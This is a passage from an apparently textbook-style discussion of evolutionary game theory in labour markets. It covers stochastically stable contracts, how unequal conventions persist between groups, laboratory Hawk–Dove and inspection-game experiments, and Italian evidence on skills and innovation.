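*Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* adds the assumption that people make mistakes less often when those mistakes would reduce their payoffs more. If deviations are also intentional, the result is the *egalitarian solution*, which gives both sides equal payoffs. If they are not, the result is a new solution, the "Logit bargaining solution".

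For a numerical comparison, suppose a contract can give the worker any payoff w between 0 and 10, and gives the employer 20 − w²/5.

| Deviations from best replies | Long-run contract | Worker | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Intentional | Nash | 5.8 | 13.3 |
| Intentional, and rarer when costly | Egalitarian | 7.8 | 7.8 |

Doubling all the employer's payoffs would change the third contract but not the first two, because in the model that produces the third, the size of a payoff determines how strongly it discourages mistakes.

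### When workers outnumber employers

In the model of Naidu and colleagues, the smaller population has an advantage. A large share of a group is more likely to deviate at the same time by chance when the group is small, and in this model deviations benefit the group that makes them. In *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) use this result to explain how unequal customs can last without legal backing, even if they reduce total output.

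Suppose that an equal contract gives a worker and an employer 4 each, while an unequal one gives the worker 1 and the employer 6. If all deviations are intentional, the unequal contract ends when 60% of workers deviate, and the equal one ends when 80% of employers do. With 100 people on each side, that means 60 workers or 80 employers, so the equal contract is stochastically stable. With 200 workers and 100 employers, it means 120 workers or 80 employers, so the unequal contract is stochastically stable despite its lower total payoff. The stable contract changes when there are four workers for every three employers.

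Hwang and colleagues also let people deviate against their own interests, with probability ε^ι instead of ε. The exponent ι measures how intentional deviations are, and the standard model has ι = 1. In this example, if 20 employers offered the equal contract by mistake, workers would start to insist on it. Each such mistake counts as ι ordinary ones, so the unequal contract is stochastically stable only if 20ι > 80, or ι > 4. For the unequal contract to be stochastically stable, workers must therefore be numerous enough and employers must seldom make generous offers by mistake.

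If deviations are independent, the share who deviate varies less from period to period in a large group, which puts the group at a disadvantage. A workforce that deviates less often is at the same kind of disadvantage. This differs from the familiar argument that large groups find it hard to organise because each member prefers to leave the effort to others, since nobody here considers doing so.

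### Conventions that treat groups differently

The economist Lawrence Blume studied a model of *statistical discrimination*, in which employers judge a worker's skill partly by her group and workers decide whether to acquire skills. If employers expect little of a group, they may not reward its workers' skills. Those workers then have less reason to acquire skills, so the employers' low expectations can prove correct.

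To apply mistake counting to this problem, suppose that the 100 firms in the training game choose whether to offer skilled jobs to members of each of two groups, instead of whether to innovate, with the same payoffs as before. Each group plays a separate game with the firms, so one may be at the better equilibrium and the other at the poorer one, even if their members are equally able. In a group of 100, leaving the poorer equilibrium takes 50 mistakes and leaving the better one takes 40. In a group of 20, mistakes by ten workers are enough to leave either equilibrium, so this group moves between them much more often.

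In *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions*, Cochran and O'Connor (2019) asked how often unfair conventions arise between groups with identical skills and preferences. In their game, one member of each group first chooses to shirk, work or toil on a joint project, which leaves them free time worth 6, 5 or 4 respectively. If their combined effort is sufficient, they produce something worth 10, and each demands 4, 5 or 6 of it. If the demands total more than 10, neither gets anything from the project.

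In simulations of the replicator dynamics from random starting points, only 20% of runs ended with equal work and equal rewards. In another 11%, one group worked more and received more. In the remaining 69%, rewards did not match contributions, and in 19% of all runs one group shirked and took the larger share. Letting people adjust their demands to their partner's effort reduced inequitable outcomes only to 56% of runs. In a different model, groups of ten chose best replies to their last ten memories, and inequitable conventions still emerged about half the time.

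Dividing people into groups mattered for this result. In a single population, 60% of runs ended with equal work for equal pay. Group membership helps partners coordinate on who does more and who gets more, much as the division into customers and staff determined who went through the door first.

These percentages describe which convention a society reaches first, which may not be the one that lasts longest under repeated mistakes. In the final stage taken alone, two people each demand 4, 5 or 6 out of 10. An equal split fails if 20% of one group start demanding 6, because the other group then does better by settling for 4. A convention that gives one group 4 and the other 6 fails if about 17% of the disadvantaged group start demanding 5. Equal division is therefore stochastically stable, but a society that starts with an unequal convention may take a very long time to reach it.

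### How long the long run is

The main objection to stochastic stability is the length of this wait. With 100 firms and a 10% chance of error, 40 or more firms err in the same period about once in 3 × 10¹⁴ periods, or roughly 900 billion years if a period is a day. As Hwang and colleagues explain, the number of deviations needed rises in proportion to the population, so the expected wait rises exponentially. In this example, every ten additional firms multiply it by about 22. In a large, well-mixed economy, the starting point is a much better predictor of behavior over the next century than the stationary distribution.

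Some conventions last for centuries. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2017), in *The Evolution of Egalitarian Sociolinguistic Conventions*, observe that many Indo-European languages kept formal and familiar words for "you" for at least 500 years, although egalitarians repeatedly challenged the practice. But a theory of long-run behaviour must also explain how conventions can change within a realistic time.

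People may interact mainly with their neighbours, as in a model by Glenn Ellison that Hwang and colleagues build on. If firms and workers alternate around a ring, each firm deals with two workers and each worker with two firms. If one firm at the better equilibrium stops innovating by mistake, the workers on either side earn 2 on average by training and 2.5 by not training. They stop training if they reconsider before the firm corrects its mistake. The next firm along then has one skilled and one unskilled worker and earns 6 whether or not it innovates, so it may stop innovating too. A single mistake can spread this way around a ring of any size.

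The opposite change does not spread so easily. If one worker at the poorer equilibrium trains by mistake, the two firms beside her may start to innovate. But only one of the two firms beside each of the next workers is then innovative, so those workers don't train, and the change stops unless somebody else makes a mistake. Local interaction can therefore make the move to the poorer equilibrium fast but leave the move out of it slow.

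Hwang and colleagues extend their result to local networks. An unequal convention can still be stochastically stable if the disadvantaged group interacts mostly locally and the elite interacts more widely.

Waiting times are also short in small groups. In an isolated district with ten firms and ten workers, at least four firms err in the same period about once every 78 periods, and at least five workers do so about once every 610. If the first event always moved the district to the poorer equilibrium and the second always moved it back, the district would spend roughly nine tenths of its time at the poorer one. In an economy of many such districts, most would be poor at any given time, though individual districts would keep switching.

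Finally, people may change their behaviour together. Young considers ideas that several members of one population adopt at once. If ten people adopt each idea, leaving the poorer equilibrium takes five ideas and leaving the better one takes four. The poorer equilibrium is still the harder one to leave, but the wait for a shift is far shorter. An employers' association or a trade union could have this effect.

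Agreements *between* firms and workers can reverse the ranking. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) argues that ordinary stochastic stability can give unrealistic results when people act in coalitions. In the training game, a worker and a firm at the poorer equilibrium would both gain by agreeing to train and innovate together, but no such pair could gain by leaving the better equilibrium. Like the newcomers who match with each other, these partners don't need many mistakes to occur, but they must find each other and keep their agreement.

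## How the predictions compare with experiments and labour-market data

The theory predicts that a game can end differently in one population than in two, even if the payoffs are the same. Laboratory experiments are well suited to test this because the experimenter sets the payoffs and decides who plays against whom. Outside the laboratory, the payoffs of firms and workers are unknown, so field studies test the training game's assumption that skills and innovation raise each other's returns.

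### Hawk–Dove in the laboratory

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) ran the first systematic test of this prediction in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*. They had 94 students play Hawk–Dove for money with the following payoffs.

| Payoff to the row | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 15 |
| Dove | 3 | 9 |

In the mixed equilibrium, two thirds of players choose Hawk. A single population should settle there, while two populations should move until one is all Hawks and the other all Doves.

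Each session had 20 two-minute periods. Subjects could switch strategies at any time, and earned money continuously at a rate that depended on their opponents' current choices. In ten periods, each subject played against everyone else in the session, usually 11 people. In the other ten, the same people were split into two groups, usually of six, and played only against the other group. Nobody told them which arrangement they were in, and they could not easily tell from the screen.

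The table compares the predictions with the estimates for the end of a period. Separation is the share of Hawks in the more hawkish group minus the share in the other. Even in a single population, chance produces a separation of about 21 percentage points between two sets of six people.

| | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
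|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Hawks overall | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Separation (percentage points) | 21 | 23 | 100 | 60 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

The one-population predictions are very accurate. With two populations, one group moved toward Hawk and the other toward Dove, as predicted, but they did not separate completely within two minutes. Most of the remaining mixing was in the dovish group, whose members had less to lose by deviating. Switching from Dove to Hawk lowers a player's payoff by 3 when all opponents play Hawk, while switching from Hawk to Dove lowers it by 6 when all opponents play Dove.

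The length of play seems to matter, because an experiment that stops early can make a mixed equilibrium look stable when it is a saddle. Oprea and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Daniel Friedman in which subjects played each game only 10 to 16 times in a row. With two populations, play came within one player of a pure equilibrium in 14% of cases and stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81%.

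The results also support Nash's mass-action interpretation. Most subjects in the one-population periods specialised in Hawk or Dove instead of randomising. At any moment only about 60% of them were using the better-paid strategy, but the others lost little because the two strategies earned almost the same.

Under the replicator equation, whichever population starts with more Hawks should become the hawkish one, but this more detailed prediction did less well. Oprea and colleagues could check it because the computer chose everyone's first action at random in each period. When one group started above two thirds Hawks and the other below, the starting point had a clear effect. The group that had been hawkish in the previous period became hawkish again in 17 of 19 cases when the starting point favoured it, but in only 9 of 20 when the starting point favoured the other group.

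But when the initial share of Hawks was above two thirds in both groups, or below it in both, the previous period's outcome recurred in 16 of 19 cases, and starting with more Hawks had no detectable effect. Subjects evidently remembered the last period, whereas the replicator equation uses only the current shares.

The separation of the groups supports all dynamics that favour the better-paid strategy, not the replicator equation in particular. In the two-population periods, subjects could see their own payoff and their opponents' average, but not how others in their own group were doing. They could learn which strategy paid better but could not copy a successful member of their own group, so the experiment does not show that people imitate.

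The screen also showed exactly how many opponents were playing Hawk. Arigapudi and colleagues predict stable mixing in two populations when people see only a few past interactions, so this experiment does not rule out their prediction.

### Contests within and between groups

*Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games* (Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2016) uses the same payoffs to study the cases in between. The 144 subjects took part in six sessions, each with two groups of 12. Each subject chose one action to play against both groups, and her payoff was a weighted average of her payoffs against her own group and the other group. Each session used six weights in random order, for 210 seconds each.

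The replicator equations predict no separation if the other group's weight is below one half, and complete separation if it is above two thirds. Between these values, one group should play only Hawk while the other mixes. At a weight of 60%, for example, a sixth of the mixing group should play Hawk. The table shows separation over the last minute of play.

| Weight of the other group | Predicted separation (points) | Observed separation (points) |
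|---|---|---|
| 0, 20% or 40% | 0 | Between 0 and 13 |
| 60% | 83 | About 15 in three sessions; 31, 37 and 65 in the others |
| 80% | 100 | 45 in one session; 70 to 95 in the others |
| 100% | 100 | 93 on average |

The two populations separated almost completely in this experiment. Longer periods and larger groups may explain why separation was greater than in Oprea and colleagues' experiment, but the two designs differ in too many ways to be sure. The change near a weight of one half also appears in the data. In all six sessions, separation was greater at a weight of 60% than at 40%, and greater still at 80%.

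The prediction is least accurate at 60%. According to the replicator equations, a small gap between the groups initially grows only a fifth as fast at 60% as at 100%, so three and a half minutes may have been too short for some sessions to reach the predicted state.

The dovish groups again deviated more. With a weight of 100%, at least 96% of every hawkish group played Hawk, but in several sessions almost 20% of the dovish group did too. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some of these subjects were trying to push play towards the equilibrium in which their own group would earn 15 instead of 3. The replicator equation leaves out this motive, since these subjects would be accepting a lower payoff now in the hope of changing what others do. With a weight of 80%, the groups in some sessions exchanged roles several times.

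Random error is another explanation. At the mixed equilibrium both strategies have the same expected payoff, so people who choose with some error pick each about half the time, which pulls the share of Hawks below two thirds. Errors also stop two separated groups from each settling entirely on one strategy. *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game* (Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez, 2017) derives both effects from a smoothed best-reply rule and finds both in its data. The first effect is not universal, however, because the single populations in Oprea and colleagues' experiment played Hawk slightly more often than predicted.

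Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the theory to all symmetric two-by-two games and tested 48 variants in continuous time. The results again agreed with most of the theory but deviated from it systematically.

### Inspection games between employers and workers

The monitoring game has only a mixed equilibrium, and the replicator equations predict endless cycles around it. Nosenzo and colleagues tested an inspection game of this kind in 2014, with these payoffs.

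| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Employee works | 20, 30 | 20, 45 |
| Employee shirks | 15, 10 | 35, 5 |

The first number in each pair of payoffs is the employee's and the second is the employer's. In equilibrium, employers inspect 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time. In the basic version of the experiment, 17 pairs played at least 70 rounds. Over the first 70 rounds, employers inspected 70% of the time, and their inspection rate rose to about 75% in the last third. But employees shirked only 46% of the time, and this rate hardly changed.

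At these average rates, employees had little reason to change, since shirking would earn 21 and working 20. Employers, however, would earn about 27 by not inspecting and 21 by inspecting. If they had responded to average payoffs, inspections should have become rarer instead of more common.

Each employer faced the same employee throughout the experiment, so an inspection could influence that employee's later behaviour. A repeated game like this can have many equilibria besides the mixed one. In one example, the employee works in most rounds and shirks only occasionally, and the employer never inspects. Both keep to this pattern because they know that a breach would return them to the mixed equilibrium. The experiment therefore resembles a long employment relationship more than random matching in a large labour market, so its result is not a clear failure of the two-population theory.

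In four further versions, with 18 pairs each, employers could also spend up to five points to punish or reward the employee. Each point spent changed the employee's payoff by three points.

| Employer's additional option | Inspections | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 46% |
| Punish, but only after inspecting | 56% | 29% |
| Reward, but only after inspecting | 76% | 29% |
| Punish in any round | 55% | 29% |
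| Reward in any round | 32% | 15% |

Punishing and rewarding cost the employer money, so these options would have no effect if employers and employees met only once and cared only about money. But when employers could reward freely and had not inspected, they rewarded 95% of the employees who worked. Employees who received the maximum reward in this situation shirked in 2% of the following rounds, compared with 32% for those who received nothing. People who interact repeatedly can thus reach outcomes far from the mixed equilibrium.

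Another experiment tested the counterintuitive prediction that the equilibrium rate of shirking depends on the employer's payoffs. If a firm in the monitoring game must pay a bonus of 1 to each worker it monitors and finds working, monitoring becomes more expensive and the equilibrium share of shirkers rises from 25% to 40%. If workers caught shirking instead pay the firm a fine of 1, monitoring becomes more profitable and the share falls from 25% to 20%.

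*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared bonuses and fines in an inspection game and found that fines reduced shirking, as predicted. Their summary, *Inducing Good Behaviour*, reports that bonuses did not make employees work harder. This is at least compatible with the theory, and is hard to explain if workers simply respond to their own rewards. The summary also reports that joint earnings were 19% higher with fines. The gains went to employers, while workers earned less than they did without fines.

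### Do laboratory populations cycle?

The inspection experiment does not settle whether play cycles, because the average across 17 pairs can look steady if they cycle out of step. Chance also hides small cycles. If each of 17 employees shirks with a constant probability of 25%, the share who shirk still varies by about 10 percentage points from round to round.

Matching everyone with the whole opposing population removes some of this noise. Friedman and Zhao (2021), in *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, studied two games that each have a single, mixed equilibrium. They compared random pairs with population matching, and discrete with continuous time. Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour relatively well under population matching. In every version, it predicted behaviour better than *maximin* play, in which each player chooses the mixture with the highest guaranteed payoff.

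Average play in the monitoring game can match the equilibrium even if behaviour hasn't settled, because the game's replicator cycles have the same averages as its equilibrium. To tell whether behaviour has settled, we need to look at the order in which the shares change. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* describes an earlier one-population experiment with 30 sessions of eight subjects, who each played everyone else for 100 rounds. Average play was close to equilibrium, and the experimenters found no cycles, even in a version whose equilibrium should have been unstable. In that version, however, play was further from equilibrium than chance would explain.

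That experiment used discrete rounds. Benndorf and colleagues cite later work on limit cycles in rock–paper–scissors as an example of what continuous-time experiments can detect. *Eigenmanifold in Game* (2026) studies movement in laboratory games through human experiments with continuous strategies.

Average play is not always close to a Nash equilibrium. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) studied a game similar to rock–paper–scissors or matching pennies in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*. Average play was close to a correlated equilibrium that gave higher payoffs than the game's only Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, another name for Hawk–Dove, subjects approached a pure equilibrium in some versions and colluded in others. The evidence for separation in two-population Hawk–Dove is therefore considerably stronger than that for closed loops in the monitoring game.

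### Skills and innovation in Italy

The main empirical question about the training game is whether the payoffs have the assumed form. Colonna (2014) addressed this in *Innovation and Human Capital* with a model based on Redding's, in which workers decide whether to get a degree and firms decide how much to invest in research. In the model, innovation is more productive with skilled workers, and skilled workers are cheaper to recruit when there are more of them.

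Italy spent 1.3% of its national income on research and development, compared with 1.9% in the euro area. Colonna used household survey data from 2004 to 2011 on people aged 26 to 54 who had completed secondary school.

| | Graduates among employed people | Wage premium for graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 17% | 40% |
| France | 33% | 34% |
| Spain | 35% | 55% |
| Germany | 42% | 40% |

Graduates were much scarcer in Italy than in Germany but earned the same wage premium. If the two countries differed only in the supply of graduates, the premium should have been higher in Italy, so Italian firms' demand for graduates must also have been weaker. This fits a trap of low skills and low innovation, but also an economy that specialises in industries that need few graduates.

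To separate these explanations, Colonna estimated the model's parameters by the generalised method of moments, which chooses the values that bring the model's predictions closest to selected statistics in the data. The statistics included wages and the share of graduates by region, industry and firm size. When the number of available workers of a given type rises by 1%, the estimated cost of recruiting one falls by 2.0% in Italy, but only 0.8% to 0.9% in the other three countries. The paper's introduction gives different figures for the others, 1% for Spain and 0.2% for France and Germany, but the fall is still largest in Italy.

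Colonna then simulated removing Italy's differences one at a time. Its more costly matching of workers and firms explained almost half of the gap in innovation, and its bias towards industries that use less skilled labour explained up to 30%. These percentages depend heavily on the model. Colonna inferred recruiting costs from the relation between graduates' wage premia and unemployment across regions, rather than observing them, so any other factor that affects both would distort the estimate.

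Firm size is another complication. In the sample, 47% of Italian employees worked in firms with at most ten people, compared with 24% in Germany. Colonna argues that a shortage of skills keeps firms small. But small firms may innovate less for other reasons, such as a lack of finance, and so offer graduates fewer jobs.

The estimates do not clearly establish a trap. Colonna finds that skilled and unskilled workers are close substitutes in all four countries. Colonna writes in the introduction that high substitutability can produce multiple equilibria, but states in a later proposition that multiple equilibria require the two kinds of worker to be complements. The introduction fits the rest of the model better. When the two kinds are substitutes, the supply of skilled workers rises with demand and demand rises with supply, so the two curves can cross more than once, though they need not. Lower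 matching costs could also increase innovation by shifting a single equilibrium.

### Evidence from individual firms

*Training and Innovation in Italian Manufacturing Firms* (Antonioli, Chioatto and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of the same firms in 2017–2018 and 2019–2020 to examine how innovation relates to training existing staff and recruiting skilled workers. Overall, firms that trained more were more likely to innovate. Recruitment was associated with every type of innovation, while training mattered most for "circular" innovation, which aims to reuse materials and reduce waste.

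Antonioli and colleagues explain the link by adjustment costs, since a firm that already has skilled staff expects to spend less on training and hiring when it innovates. This supports the firms' side of the training game, in which innovation pays only with a skilled worker. They cite similar results for German and Canadian firms, and a study of Spanish firms in which training and research reinforced each other. They also cite a study of Italian firms in which the effect ran from innovation to training, as adopting new technology led to more training.

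Training and innovation may occur together even if neither makes the other more profitable. A firm that plans to innovate may train its staff in preparation, and a well-managed firm may do more of both. A firm that trains its own staff can also coordinate the two investments, whereas workers in the training game pay for training before they know which firm will hire them.

In *Innovation, on-the-job learning, and labor contracts*, Dughera, Quatraro and Vittori (2021) present a theoretical model in which a firm chooses between innovative and routine projects and between permanent and temporary contracts. Workers are more willing to learn if they have permanent jobs. Two equilibria arise only when the firm cannot coordinate its two choices, and it can then get stuck with routine projects and temporary staff.

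Most of the studies that Dughera and colleagues review find less innovation where firms use more temporary labour, as one would expect from the model. But one study finds the opposite, and in another, firms with only permanent workers were the least likely to innovate.

### Complementarity with one equilibrium or two

Whether an economy has two stable equilibria depends on whether the gain from training changes sign as more firms innovate. To determine this, one needs to know the level of payoffs as well as how they change, so even a perfect estimate of complementarity would not be enough. In the training game, complementarity is equally strong whether training costs 5 or 1, but the poorer equilibrium exists only at the higher cost.

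An invasion barrier is even harder to estimate, because it is very sensitive to the cost of training. If training cost 6 instead of 5, the share of innovative firms needed to make training worthwhile would be 80% instead of 60%. Wage data don't record all of this cost, which includes effort and time as well as fees.

Temporary policies could provide more direct evidence. If both skills and innovation stayed high or kept rising after a training subsidy ended, this would suggest that the economy had moved from one stable equilibrium to another. Researchers would have to rule out other lasting changes, such as better schools built during the programme. If skills and innovation instead fell back, the economy might have only one stable equilibrium, or it might have two and the subsidy might have been too small or too short to push it across the dividing line between them.
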